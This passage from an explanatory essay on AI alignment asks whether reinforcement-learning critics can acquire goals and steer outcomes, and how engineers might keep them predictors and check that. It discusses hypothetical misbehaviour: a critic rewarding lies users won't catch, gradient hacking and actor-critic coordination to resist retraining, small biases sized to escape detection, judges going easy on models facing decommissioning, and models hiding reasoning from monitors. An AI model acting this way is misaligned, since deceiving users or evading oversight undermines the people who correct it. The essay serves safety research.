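The experiment is weaker evidence that the critic had a goal. The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization applies to an agent's path through its environment. It compares how probable that path would be for an agent pursuing some reward and for a device pursuing nothing. A critic has no path of its own. A learned association between walls and reward is enough to explain its mistakenly high estimate at the wall. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization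 (the emergence of a learned optimizer) and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Suppose a critic is trained on levels where the coin is worth 1, and in 2% of them the end wall has no coin beside it and leads to no reward. A critic that detects only the wall does best by estimating 0.98 there, with an average squared error of 0.0196. A critic that also checks for the coin can reduce this error to zero, so training favors checking for the coin, but only weakly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for policies. If the situations that separate a proxy from the true goal are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy is still close to optimal on average, so training that only approximately maximizes average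 return may leave it in place.

### Separating the critic's errors from the actor's

Later work has found similar disagreements elsewhere. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses one network to produce both move probabilities and a value estimate. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained such networks on small games whose correct values are known. In tic-tac-toe, the system quickly learned to play optimally, yet many of its value estimates were wrong. In some positions, the network gave a high probability to a winning move but a value estimate that indicated a loss. The errors were largest in positions the system had rarely or never visited in training.

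AlphaZero's policy and value outputs shared most of their layers, but the loss scored each one separately and did not penalize disagreement between them. Tree search hid the disagreement by finding good moves anyway. Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by up to 76% with two changes to training. They sometimes chose moves from the value estimates, and they added rotated or mirrored positions where those estimates were inconsistent.

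An actor can also fail when its critic is adequate. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied systems that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They held the critic's training method constant and changed how the actor learned from the critic. On one simulated running task, an actor that imitated recorded actions, weighted by their estimated advantage, averaged 78. An actor that learned to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to the recorded behavior averaged 131.

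Actors often did worst in situations missing from the recordings. Using the critic to adjust the actor during testing improved results, so the critic's estimates contained useful information that the actor had not learned.

But relying more on the critic is also risky. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one network proposes actions and a selection rule picks among them using the critic's estimates. More proposals make it more likely that a good action is available, but also that the critic ranks one of them wrongly. If the critic badly overrates one action in 100, the chance that at least one of four random proposals is badly overrated is 4%. With 100 proposals, the chance is 63%.

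A critic can also influence which data it learns from without having a goal of doing so. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate networks for the actor and critic on 16 video games. With PPO, the separate critic's activations contained 41% more information about value than the shared network's. But the separate actor's activations also contained 37% more than the shared network's, even though it was no longer trained to predict value.

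The only remaining link between the networks was the advantage used to update the actor. Either the critic's estimates had led the actor to collect observations containing more information about value, or the update had trained the actor's network to extract more of that information. In PPO, the observations contained more information about value, but the fraction that the actor's network extracted barely changed, which supports the first explanation.

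Agents with separate networks also play better, and that alone might change what they observe. But better play can't explain the whole effect, because giving the critic an extra task that organized its activations by differences in value usually made observations more informative about value, while performance generally got worse.

Garcin and colleagues describe the critic as biasing the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's own objective easier to optimize. The critic's estimates affect the actor's updates, which change the actor's behavior, which in turn determines the critic's next training data. This can happen even if the critic doesn't represent the actor. The proof that a baseline cancels out on average does not rule this out, because PPO departs from the proof's assumptions in the ways described earlier.

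### A component rather than a mind

Steven Byrnes argues that a critic is one part of a larger machine and that treating it as an intelligent agent is a mistake. In his model of a brain-like system, a *thought generator* proposes plans and predicts their outcomes. The critic gives a positive or negative weight to each concept active in a thought and adds them up.

His example is a tired person thinking about getting candy from a locked cabinet. Suppose eating candy has a weight of +3 and standing up has a weight of −1. If the person expects to get the lock open, the candy concept might be active at 0.9, so the total is 1.7 and the person gets up. If the lock looks too hard to pick, the concept might be active at only 0.2, so the total is −0.4 and the person stays put. The world model has already predicted whether the lock will open, so the critic does not have to.

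A critic of this kind is a nearly linear function, so it has little capacity to form plans of its own. Its weights come from something like TD learning on past rewards, a simple rule that involves no planning.

Byrnes also argues that an inner agent is unnecessary when engineers have explicitly built a planner, a world model and learning rules, because these already provide what an agent needs. To produce all of that again inside one component, training would have to search through arbitrary programs, which would be extremely inefficient. He makes this argument about the world model, but it applies at least as well to a much simpler critic.

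In his view, the main danger is that the whole system works as designed and carries out a harmful plan. The planner searches for plans, the world model predicts their results, and the critic scores them. For the system to choose a harmful plan, the critic only has to score the wrong outcomes highly, as the critic in CoinRun did.

*Human preferences as RL critic values*, a forum post inspired partly by Byrnes's work, argues that a similar model gives reason for hope, because if the critic governs a system's goals, engineers could change those goals by training or editing the critic. A commenter objected that learned preferences are also stored in the actor, giving the example of someone who has never tried heroin and doesn't want to. That person's habits formed over a lifetime of other rewards, and the reward circuitry alone would not contain them. The author agreed that the actor controls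 much of behavior, but replied that the critic trained the actor and also evaluates predicted outcomes when people plan.

The CoinRun result supports the commenter's view in the case of PPO, because someone reading the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The author's view fits better when a planner uses the estimates to choose actions.

### Critics built on language models

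Byrnes's critic resembles only the last layer of a scalar language-model critic, which computes a weighted sum of activations. In Byrnes's model, training the critic changes the weights on concepts, while a different learning process forms the concepts. Training a language-model critic usually also changes the billions of parameters in the earlier layers, so it can change the concepts too.

His efficiency argument is also weaker here. A critic that begins as a language model has already learned a lot about plans and goals from pretraining on human text. A generative critic can also compare plans in its written reasoning. But these abilities don't give a critic a purpose, and regression strengthens them only to the extent that they make the critic's estimates more accurate.

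The concern about the whole system applies equally to language-model critics, because it doesn't depend on the critic being simple. If anything, a better critic makes the planner more capable.

### When a goal is stored as a belief

A commenter who discussed the model with Byrnes argued that a simple critic might stop steering the system, because it may be much worse than the world model at judging abstract plans unlike any the system has tried. The world model can also infer the system's goals and predict how well a plan would achieve them.

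The commenter described how the critic could come to rely on those predictions. Suppose the system sometimes asks itself what its goals are, and the plans that follow tend to be better. TD learning then raises the value the critic assigns to asking. The system also learns to predict carefully whether each plan will meet the stated goals. These predictions prove more reliable than the critic's own estimates, so training moves the critic toward repeating them. A goal stored as a belief then determines which plans the critic scores highly.

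Suppose the critic's own cue about a plan has an error variance of 0.16, the world model's rating has an error variance of 0.04, and the errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average puts 0.8 on the rating and 0.2 on the cue, which lowers the variance to 0.032. Regression moves the critic toward these weights. If the world model later rates a worthless plan at 1 because of a mistaken belief about the goal, and the cue correctly indicates 0, the critic's estimate is 0.8. The critic has no goal of its own in this example. It learned to use the rating because that made its estimates more accurate.

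Byrnes replied that a stored goal can motivate the system only if past rewards have given that goal a positive value. Someone could define "my utility" as the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons, but they would feel no urge to increase it. He also expects the critic to keep learning, so if it predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, the next update lowers the prediction. For example, a depressed person who puts on jazz and gets no pleasure from it learns not to put it on.

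The commenter accepted that this ruled out one version of the argument and that people probably find motivation for long projects in some other way, but still thought the most impressive long-term planning depends mainly on the world model's judgments.

Much depends on whether the correction comes in time. On tasks that take minutes, a few failed plans would reduce the critic's reliance on a bad rating. A plan that takes years may produce no clear outcome until it is too late to change course, and a frozen critic will not learn from the outcome.

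A language-model critic is a single network, and its last layer could come to rely on an activation that represents whether a plan achieves the apparent goal. Engineers might then see accurate estimates throughout training without knowing which goal that activation represents.

### An accurate critic with the wrong values

Even perfect estimates would not guarantee that a planner pursues what its designers want. Simon Skade (2026), writing as Towards_Keeperhood, gives an example in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of the series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*. An actor proposes a chatbot's next message, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic uses the world model's internal activations to predict the reward a human will give. The humans try to reward messages that are honest, helpful and harmless.

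The critic might learn to lower its estimate when a message conflicts with what the world model represents as true, or when it conflicts with what the world model represents the user as believing. The second check predicts reward better, because a falsehood that nobody notices is rewarded and a true statement that the user thinks is false is penalized. The two checks are about equally complex, so Skade expects training to favor the second.

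Suppose that of 100 messages, 80 are true and believed, 5 are true but disbelieved, 5 are false but believed, and 10 are false and disbelieved. The reward is 1 if the human believes the message and 0 otherwise. A critic that knows only whether each message is true has an average squared error of at least 0.080, while one that knows what the human will believe has no error.

In discussions of actor-critic systems, *inner alignment* sometimes means that the critic's estimates match the reward eventually received. Skade's more accurate critic meets that standard perfectly, yet a planner that follows it will lie when it expects not to be caught. The problem comes from mistakes in human feedback, which a better critic predicts more accurately.

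Skade notes that the critic in this example starts from scratch, while current language models begin by learning from human reasoning, which probably contributes to their mostly good behavior. Critics built on language models also start from human reasoning, but it is unclear how much of that remains after long training on reward. A commenter on the post added that a critic is less likely than a world model to learn human-like concepts, because it is trained to model the reward signal rather than the environment.

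### Could the actor and critic coordinate?

In a discussion on the AI researcher Richard Ngo's forum page, one participant suggested a different possibility. Suppose a system has learned to value seeing dogs, and further training might change that. The system could "tread water" and keep this motivation by seeing dogs about as often as its critic predicts, without seeking out as many as possible. The outcomes would then match the critic's estimates, so training would change little.

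One reply was that this depends on whether the actor and critic have the same goals. If they are separate models, the critic will probably rate making no progress below the alternatives, and its estimates will help training correct the actor. If they are copies of one model, the result depends on how easily they can coordinate and on whether each copy's goals refer to itself or to something they share.

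If the actor and critic are outputs of one network with shared activations, they might behave like a single agent. The critic's estimates would then no longer need to match past outcomes, and the pair could steer its own training into strange stable states. Alignment researchers call this *gradient hacking*. The participant who raised these cases was confused about how to reason about them.

Engineers have built systems of all these kinds. For example, GenAC's actor and critic start as copies of one model, and the actor and critic in Wen and colleagues' system share weights.

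The earlier results on baselines limit what a coordinated actor and critic could do. If the critic's estimate serves only as a baseline, it cannot, on average, stop training from weakening the actor's preference for a worse option.

A critic with its own goals could steer the actor away from a better option if the actor's update used the critic's estimate of the next state's value in place of the outcome. But each time the actor tried that option, the critic's loss would correct the estimate. The actor could prevent this correction by never trying the option, though poor exploration can have the same effect without any coordination between actor and critic.

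Two outputs can share layers without cooperating, as the contradictions in Grupen and colleagues' networks show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes interference as a common problem in shared networks. The actor needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns. If the critic's loss dominates, the shared layers may become good for prediction but poor for improving the policy. To coordinate, the actor and critic would have to overcome this interference as well as the pressure of both losses.

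### A critic that shades its estimates

Suppose a critic is accurate except in 1% of states, where it lowers its estimate by 0.2 to serve some goal. This bias adds $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$ to its mean squared error. GenAC's critic had a measured error of 0.051, so such a small increase would be very hard to notice.

Checking the average estimate against the average outcome would not help much either, because the average bias is only 0.002. If each attempt succeeds half the time, engineers would need about 250,000 episodes for that bias to reach twice its standard error. In the affected states alone, 25 episodes would be enough, but the engineers would have to know which states to check.

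The gradient still reduces the bias, however little the bias adds to the total error, so the rarity of the state slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. With a step size of 0.1, a critic that stores its estimates in a table loses on average a tenth of the bias each time training visits the state. The bias falls below 0.02 after 22 visits, which takes about 2,200 episodes if one episode in 100 reaches the state.

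In a neural network, updates for other states can speed up or delay the correction because they change the same weights. The whole bias could also remain if engineers stop training once the mean squared error is within 0.001 of the lowest possible value. For this reason, a participant in another forum discussion proposed a stricter standard, under which estimates should be good on average and also almost never catastrophically wrong.

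A critic's bias can last longer if outcomes don't correct it. The biased state may never come up in training, like the far side of CoinRun's wall, or engineers may have frozen the critic. The system may avoid whatever the critic underrates, as when a tree search prunes a branch. A low estimate may also cause the failure it predicts, as with the solver that gets only one try, and then regression has no error to correct. Training may also reward an estimate for its effect on the outcome, as REINFORCE can when it scores estimates on outcomes they helped to cause.

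These conditions could preserve a bias that has no purpose. A purposeful bias would depend on what it achieves. For example, a critic that lowered its estimates to make the system give up would stop lowering them if that no longer worked. Such a critic would need some representation of how the system uses its estimates, or a training process that had selected the behavior for its effects. If it were still learning by regression, it would also need to avoid the states where outcomes would correct it, or keep the gradient from removing the computation behind the bias.

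There is no known example of a large critic with goals of its own. The closest evidence comes from language models that judge finished answers. *Context Over Content* (2026) told judges that their scores could lead to a model's retraining, decommissioning or deployment. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges flagged no more answers as unsafe than they did without this information. The effect was largest for incorrect answers. In the comparisons that showed more leniency, the share of incorrect answers flagged fell by about 17% on average.

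The judges also tended to be more lenient when told that the model might be deployed, although the paper had predicted that they would be stricter. A general reaction to high stakes explains both results at least as well as a goal of protecting the model under evaluation does. The figure of 58 includes any comparisons in which nothing changed, so it overstates how consistent the leniency was.

A network's output can also differ from what its activations represent without any intent to mislead. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested how well a judge's confidence indicated whether its verdict was right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, confidence based on the verdict scored 0.431, while an internal signal from the same judges scored 0.822. On another, the internal signal did slightly worse, scoring 0.592 against 0.622. So if a critic held more accurate information internally than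 it gave in its estimates, that would be weak evidence that it was distorting them on purpose.

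## How can a critic be kept a predictor, and how can that be checked?

Engineers can limit a critic's agency by giving it its own network, restricting what its estimates control, making it small, or training it only on episodes that its estimates did not affect. Each measure requires more memory or data, or reduces performance. The result is hard to check because a critic that steers outcomes toward its estimates can look as accurate as one that only forecasts them.

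### Separate networks

Giving the actor and critic separate weights keeps the critic's loss from changing the actor and makes it harder for the two to coordinate through shared activations. This mainly addresses the claim that a critic has an objective other than accuracy, such as one it shares with the actor. It also prevents a failure that can occur when one model both writes and scores answers, in which the model starts writing answers that are easy to score. But the critic's estimates still shape the actor's updates, and so affect the critic's later training data.

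The main drawback is the need for a second large model. According to Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, a critic the size of the actor roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization. The hardware has to hold the critic's weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. Engineers can move some of this out of GPU memory, but then they have to keep transferring it back and forth.

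### Use as a baseline only

If training uses the critic's estimate only by subtracting it from the return, a distorted estimate doesn't change the actor's average update. This restriction removes most of the effects of the critic's outputs, so it addresses the claim that a critic picks outputs for their effects.

In exchange, engineers have to run episodes to the end and train on the noisy returns. They also can't use the critic's estimates to choose actions, as the household agent in ALFWorld did, or to stop hopeless attempts early.

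The protection also fails if the baseline depends on the response it is subtracted from. Suppose confident-looking answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 20%, and the baseline is 0.8 for the confident answers and 0.2 for the hesitant ones. Each kind then has an average advantage of zero, so training does not make the actor more likely to give confident answers, even though they are usually right.

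POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, makes two attempts at each problem and takes the baseline for each attempt from the other. The actor trained this way averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, up from 25.8% before training. When each attempt supplied its own baseline instead, the average was only 40.7%.

### Small critics

A small critic has less capacity to search internally or to model how the system uses its estimates. POISE uses about the smallest critic possible, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of numbers the actor has already produced. For a 4-billion-parameter actor, there are 5,123 of these numbers, which describe the actor's activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, plus its average uncertainty about the next token.

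Choi and colleagues compared the probe with full-size critics on 20 combinations of actor and dataset. They measured both against the actor's success rate over eight attempts. The probe had the smaller average error in 16 combinations and the higher correlation in 18. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Actor (parameters) | Task | Error: full-size critic | Error: probe | Correlation: full-size critic | Correlation: probe |
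|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | Mathematics | 0.262 | 0.141 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | Coding | 0.499 | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek distilled (1.5 billion) | Coding | 0.135 | 0.196 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | Mathematics | 0.241 | 0.206 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | Coding | 0.222 | 0.233 | 0.602 | 0.623 |

The comparison favors the probe because the full-size critics saw only the prompt, while the probe also had information from one complete attempt. When the team restricted the probe to the prompt, its correlation on mathematics problems fell to 0.569, below the full-size critic's 0.676. Both kinds of critic also trained on only 4,096 examples, which may be too few for a network with billions of weights.

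A fairer comparison is with a PPO critic that reads the response as the actor writes it. Actors trained with such a critic scored 49.3% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for those trained with POISE. On a wider set of 17 benchmarks, POISE scored 0.9 points higher with one actor and 0.6 points higher with another. So the probe does about as well as a full-size critic with a small fraction of the compute.

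In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used a separate critic much smaller than the actor. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter actor, though less than a full-size critic did. Adding a second small critic and averaging the two estimates hardly helped, because both critics started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data and gave nearly identical estimates. They then divided the responses to each prompt between the two critics. Actors trained this way beat those trained with ordinary PPO by more than 6% at 4 billion parameters and by about 3% at 8 and 14 billion, and peak memory use fell by 20%. The performance gains were measured on the actors, so they don't show directly how accurate the small critics were.

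Liu and colleagues also skip the actor's update at points where the two critics agree most closely. In one setting, skipping the closest 20% raised accuracy by about 6 points. But the critics' estimates then determine which parts of a response the actor learns from, as well as supplying a baseline. If both critics wrongly gave the same low estimate to a promising step, the actor would not learn from that step.

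Making a critic small is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The transformers that learned to run TD learning internally had only 162 trainable weights. A linear probe can't search by itself, but POISE's probe reads activations from a large actor that may be planning, so it isn't fully separate from the actor. Training the probe does not change the actor's weights, though, and an attempt gets no credit for shifting the other attempt's baseline.

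### Training on episodes the estimate did not affect

Engineers can adapt Armstrong's counterfactual oracle by training the critic only on episodes in which the system ignored the critic's estimate. Even a critic that learns by trial and error then gets no credit for steering the system. Engineers can still use the estimates to control the system in all other episodes.

One drawback is that if the system ignores the estimate in a tenth of episodes, it has to run ten times as many to give the critic the same amount of training. The episodes where it ignores the estimate can also waste tries. If the solver from the earlier example gets 20 tries in each of those episodes, the average for a problem it can't solve rises from one try to 2.9.

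The critic also learns to predict episodes that differ from the ones that occur when the system acts on its estimates. Suppose a solver has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try. With 20 tries, it succeeds 33% of the time, so the critic learns an estimate of 0.33. That estimate is below the threshold of 0.5, so when the system acts on it, the solver gets one try and succeeds only 2% of the time.

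Ignoring the critic's estimate in one episode doesn't undo the critic's earlier influence on the actor, which may have learned from thousands of past estimates.

### What the Scientist AI proposal requires

Scientist AI is a proposal for a powerful predictor with no stake in what its answers bring about. The original paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges that a system that only answers questions still influences the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out what training would have to look like for such a system not to choose answers by their effects. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data, under these rules:

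- The data stay fixed throughout a training run. If the predictor's answers have consequences, engineers can record them for a later run, but only as ordinary observations.
- The objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired.
- The predictor treats its own published answer as an outside intervention. It learns to forecast what would happen if the answer were 0.1 or 0.9, but no training signal flows back through that answer.
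- The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

Sometimes several answers would each be accurate once published, like 0.1 and 0.878 for the solver. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such answers to ordinary code outside the network, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. The code can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

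They also propose a stricter mathematical condition, *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only by a relabeling, training must treat them alike. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast whenever the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring only accuracy would let a predictor push the number in either direction.

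Suppose a predictor pushed the number toward +10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the number was below +10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because the mirror symmetry between left and right requires that if it forecasts 0.75 at +5, it forecasts 0.25 at −5, which pushes the number away from +10. The condition does not rule out steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

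The safety argument then multiplies two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized networks with similar loss. The other is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one such network in a million were dangerous and training made dangerous ones 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them. Their argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They also concede that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a network's behavior.

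### Could a critic in a reinforcement-learning loop qualify?

A critic trained by regression meets part of the rule against rewarding consequences, since its update gives no credit for the effects of its estimates. It doesn't meet the requirement for fixed data, because its estimates help train the actor, whose behavior then supplies the critic's next training data. A generative critic trained by trial and error is further from the proposal. Its accuracy reward becomes a reward for consequences whenever its estimates affect the outcomes used to score them.

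Engineers could come closer to keeping the critic a predictor by training in rounds. They would freeze the critic while the actor trains, record the episodes, and then train a new critic on them. The new critic's input would include how the system used each earlier estimate, such as how many tries the system allowed. Engineers would choose among critic checkpoints by their prediction error on recorded episodes, never by how well the actor did.

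The frozen critic would fall behind the actor. In one of Choi and colleagues' runs, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps. If a critic had been accurate at the start and then frozen, its estimates would have been about 0.2 too low on average by step 100. If the critic were used as a baseline, this bias would mostly add noise, but a system that used the estimates to decide when to give up would give up too often.

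Pretraining is another obstacle, because most critics in language-model training start from an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues don't want their predictor to start from one, because such models may have absorbed human drives from the text they learned to imitate. They also want training data that distinguish established facts from things people have said.

A critic that met every requirement could still be part of a system that pursues reward, as Jørgensen and colleagues' result about the actor-critic pair shows. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore places the predictor within a wider system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

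### Changing what the estimate influences

A critic in training passes the causal test for agency just by staying accurate, so a test for steering must check whether the critic's predictions change more than accuracy requires.

Engineers could check whether a critic has stayed a predictor by comparing two critics that start from the same weights. The live critic's estimates determine what the system does. The control critic learns from a recording of the same episodes, so its estimates don't affect the system's behavior.

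Suppose the live critic learns by trial and error, scores each problem from 0 to 10 before the solver starts, and at first gives scores of 1 and 9 equally often. Half of the problems then get one try and half get up to 20, and the average success rate is 0.489. The control critic moves toward a score of 5, which is the most accurate single score for the recording. The live critic moves toward 1, because that score makes the solver give up after one try, so its failure is easy to predict. Accuracy on the shared episodes doesn't explain the difference.

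The comparison has to use early episodes, because once the live critic has settled on a score of 1, new recordings contain only single tries and the control critic will learn the same score.

With regression, both critics apply the same updates to the same data, so they should end up the same. A difference would point to something the engineers had overlooked, such as a gradient that reaches the actor. Trial-and-error training adds random variation. If final estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about 50 runs of each kind, which would take a lot of compute for a large critic.

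A positive result would show that training gives credit for effects, but not that the finished network represents a goal. A negative result applies only to the kind of influence the engineers tested. In the closest experiments, Krueger and colleagues moved very small learners between copies of an environment. Nobody appears to have run this test on a large critic.

### Looking for errors where influence is greatest

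A critic that distorts its estimates because of their effects is most likely to do so where those effects are largest. Engineers can measure an estimate's influence by randomly raising or lowering it slightly in some episodes and comparing the outcomes. In the solver example, adding 0.05 to an estimate of 0.48 raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.878, while adding 0.05 to an estimate of 0.2 has no effect. Engineers can then check whether the critic's errors are larger, or lean in one direction, where its estimates have more influence.

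A bias confined to a few states is hard to find unless engineers know which states to check, and they can measure influence to learn where to start.

However, errors can grow with influence for reasons unrelated to agency. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high by about 0.15 on average because it is the largest of ten noisy numbers. Engineers would need to compare the critic with one that has similar random errors and no influence.

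The test can also miss steering altogether, because the estimate of 0.1 that makes the solver give up is accurate. This case can be found only by giving the solver 20 tries regardless of the estimate.

Researchers have measured critics' errors in several ways, but no published study appears to have sorted a large critic's errors by how much influence its estimates had.

### Probing for plans and goals

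Engineers could test a critic with the method Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent, editing a plan in the critic's activations to see whether its value estimate changes. Reading the activations alone is not enough. Choi and colleagues, for example, could read value from the activations of actors that nobody had trained to estimate it.

An accurate critic may need to represent what the actor plans to do, so finding a plan inside the critic would not show that the critic has a goal. The critic may even represent how the system will use the critic's estimate, since Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers.

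A more revealing edit would change what the critic represents about its influence. Suppose a critic gives an estimate of 0.45 because it represents the solver's threshold as 0.5 and favors making the solver give up. If engineers change the represented threshold to 0.3, the critic's estimate should fall below 0.3. A critic that aims only to be accurate has no reason to stay just under the threshold, because the accurate estimates are still 0.1 and 0.878.

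Researchers have run only parts of this test on critics. Wang and colleagues examined the weights of small value networks, and Langosco and colleagues edited the CoinRun critic's input rather than its activations. No one appears to have published a case of editing a plan or goal inside a large critic. Failing to find a plan or goal would also prove little, because engineers can only find representations they thought to look for.

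### The limits of inspection in December 2026

A generative critic's written reasoning is becoming less informative, though reading it may seem easier than probing the critic's activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

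One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, and it did so without written work. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

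AISI did not test value critics. But a generative critic built on a newer model could do much of its reasoning without writing it down, and a reward like GenAC's would not discourage this.

Inspecting activations has limits too. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proven difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. The team made this shift partly because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

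Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the units his team examined in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that surveys reactions to the work, calls it an important advance but rejects the idea that it nearly solves interpretability. Knowing what each unit does would make it easier to find one that represents how the system uses a critic's estimate. Engineers would still need to edit that unit to learn whether the critic uses it to make its estimates more accurate or to steer the outcome.
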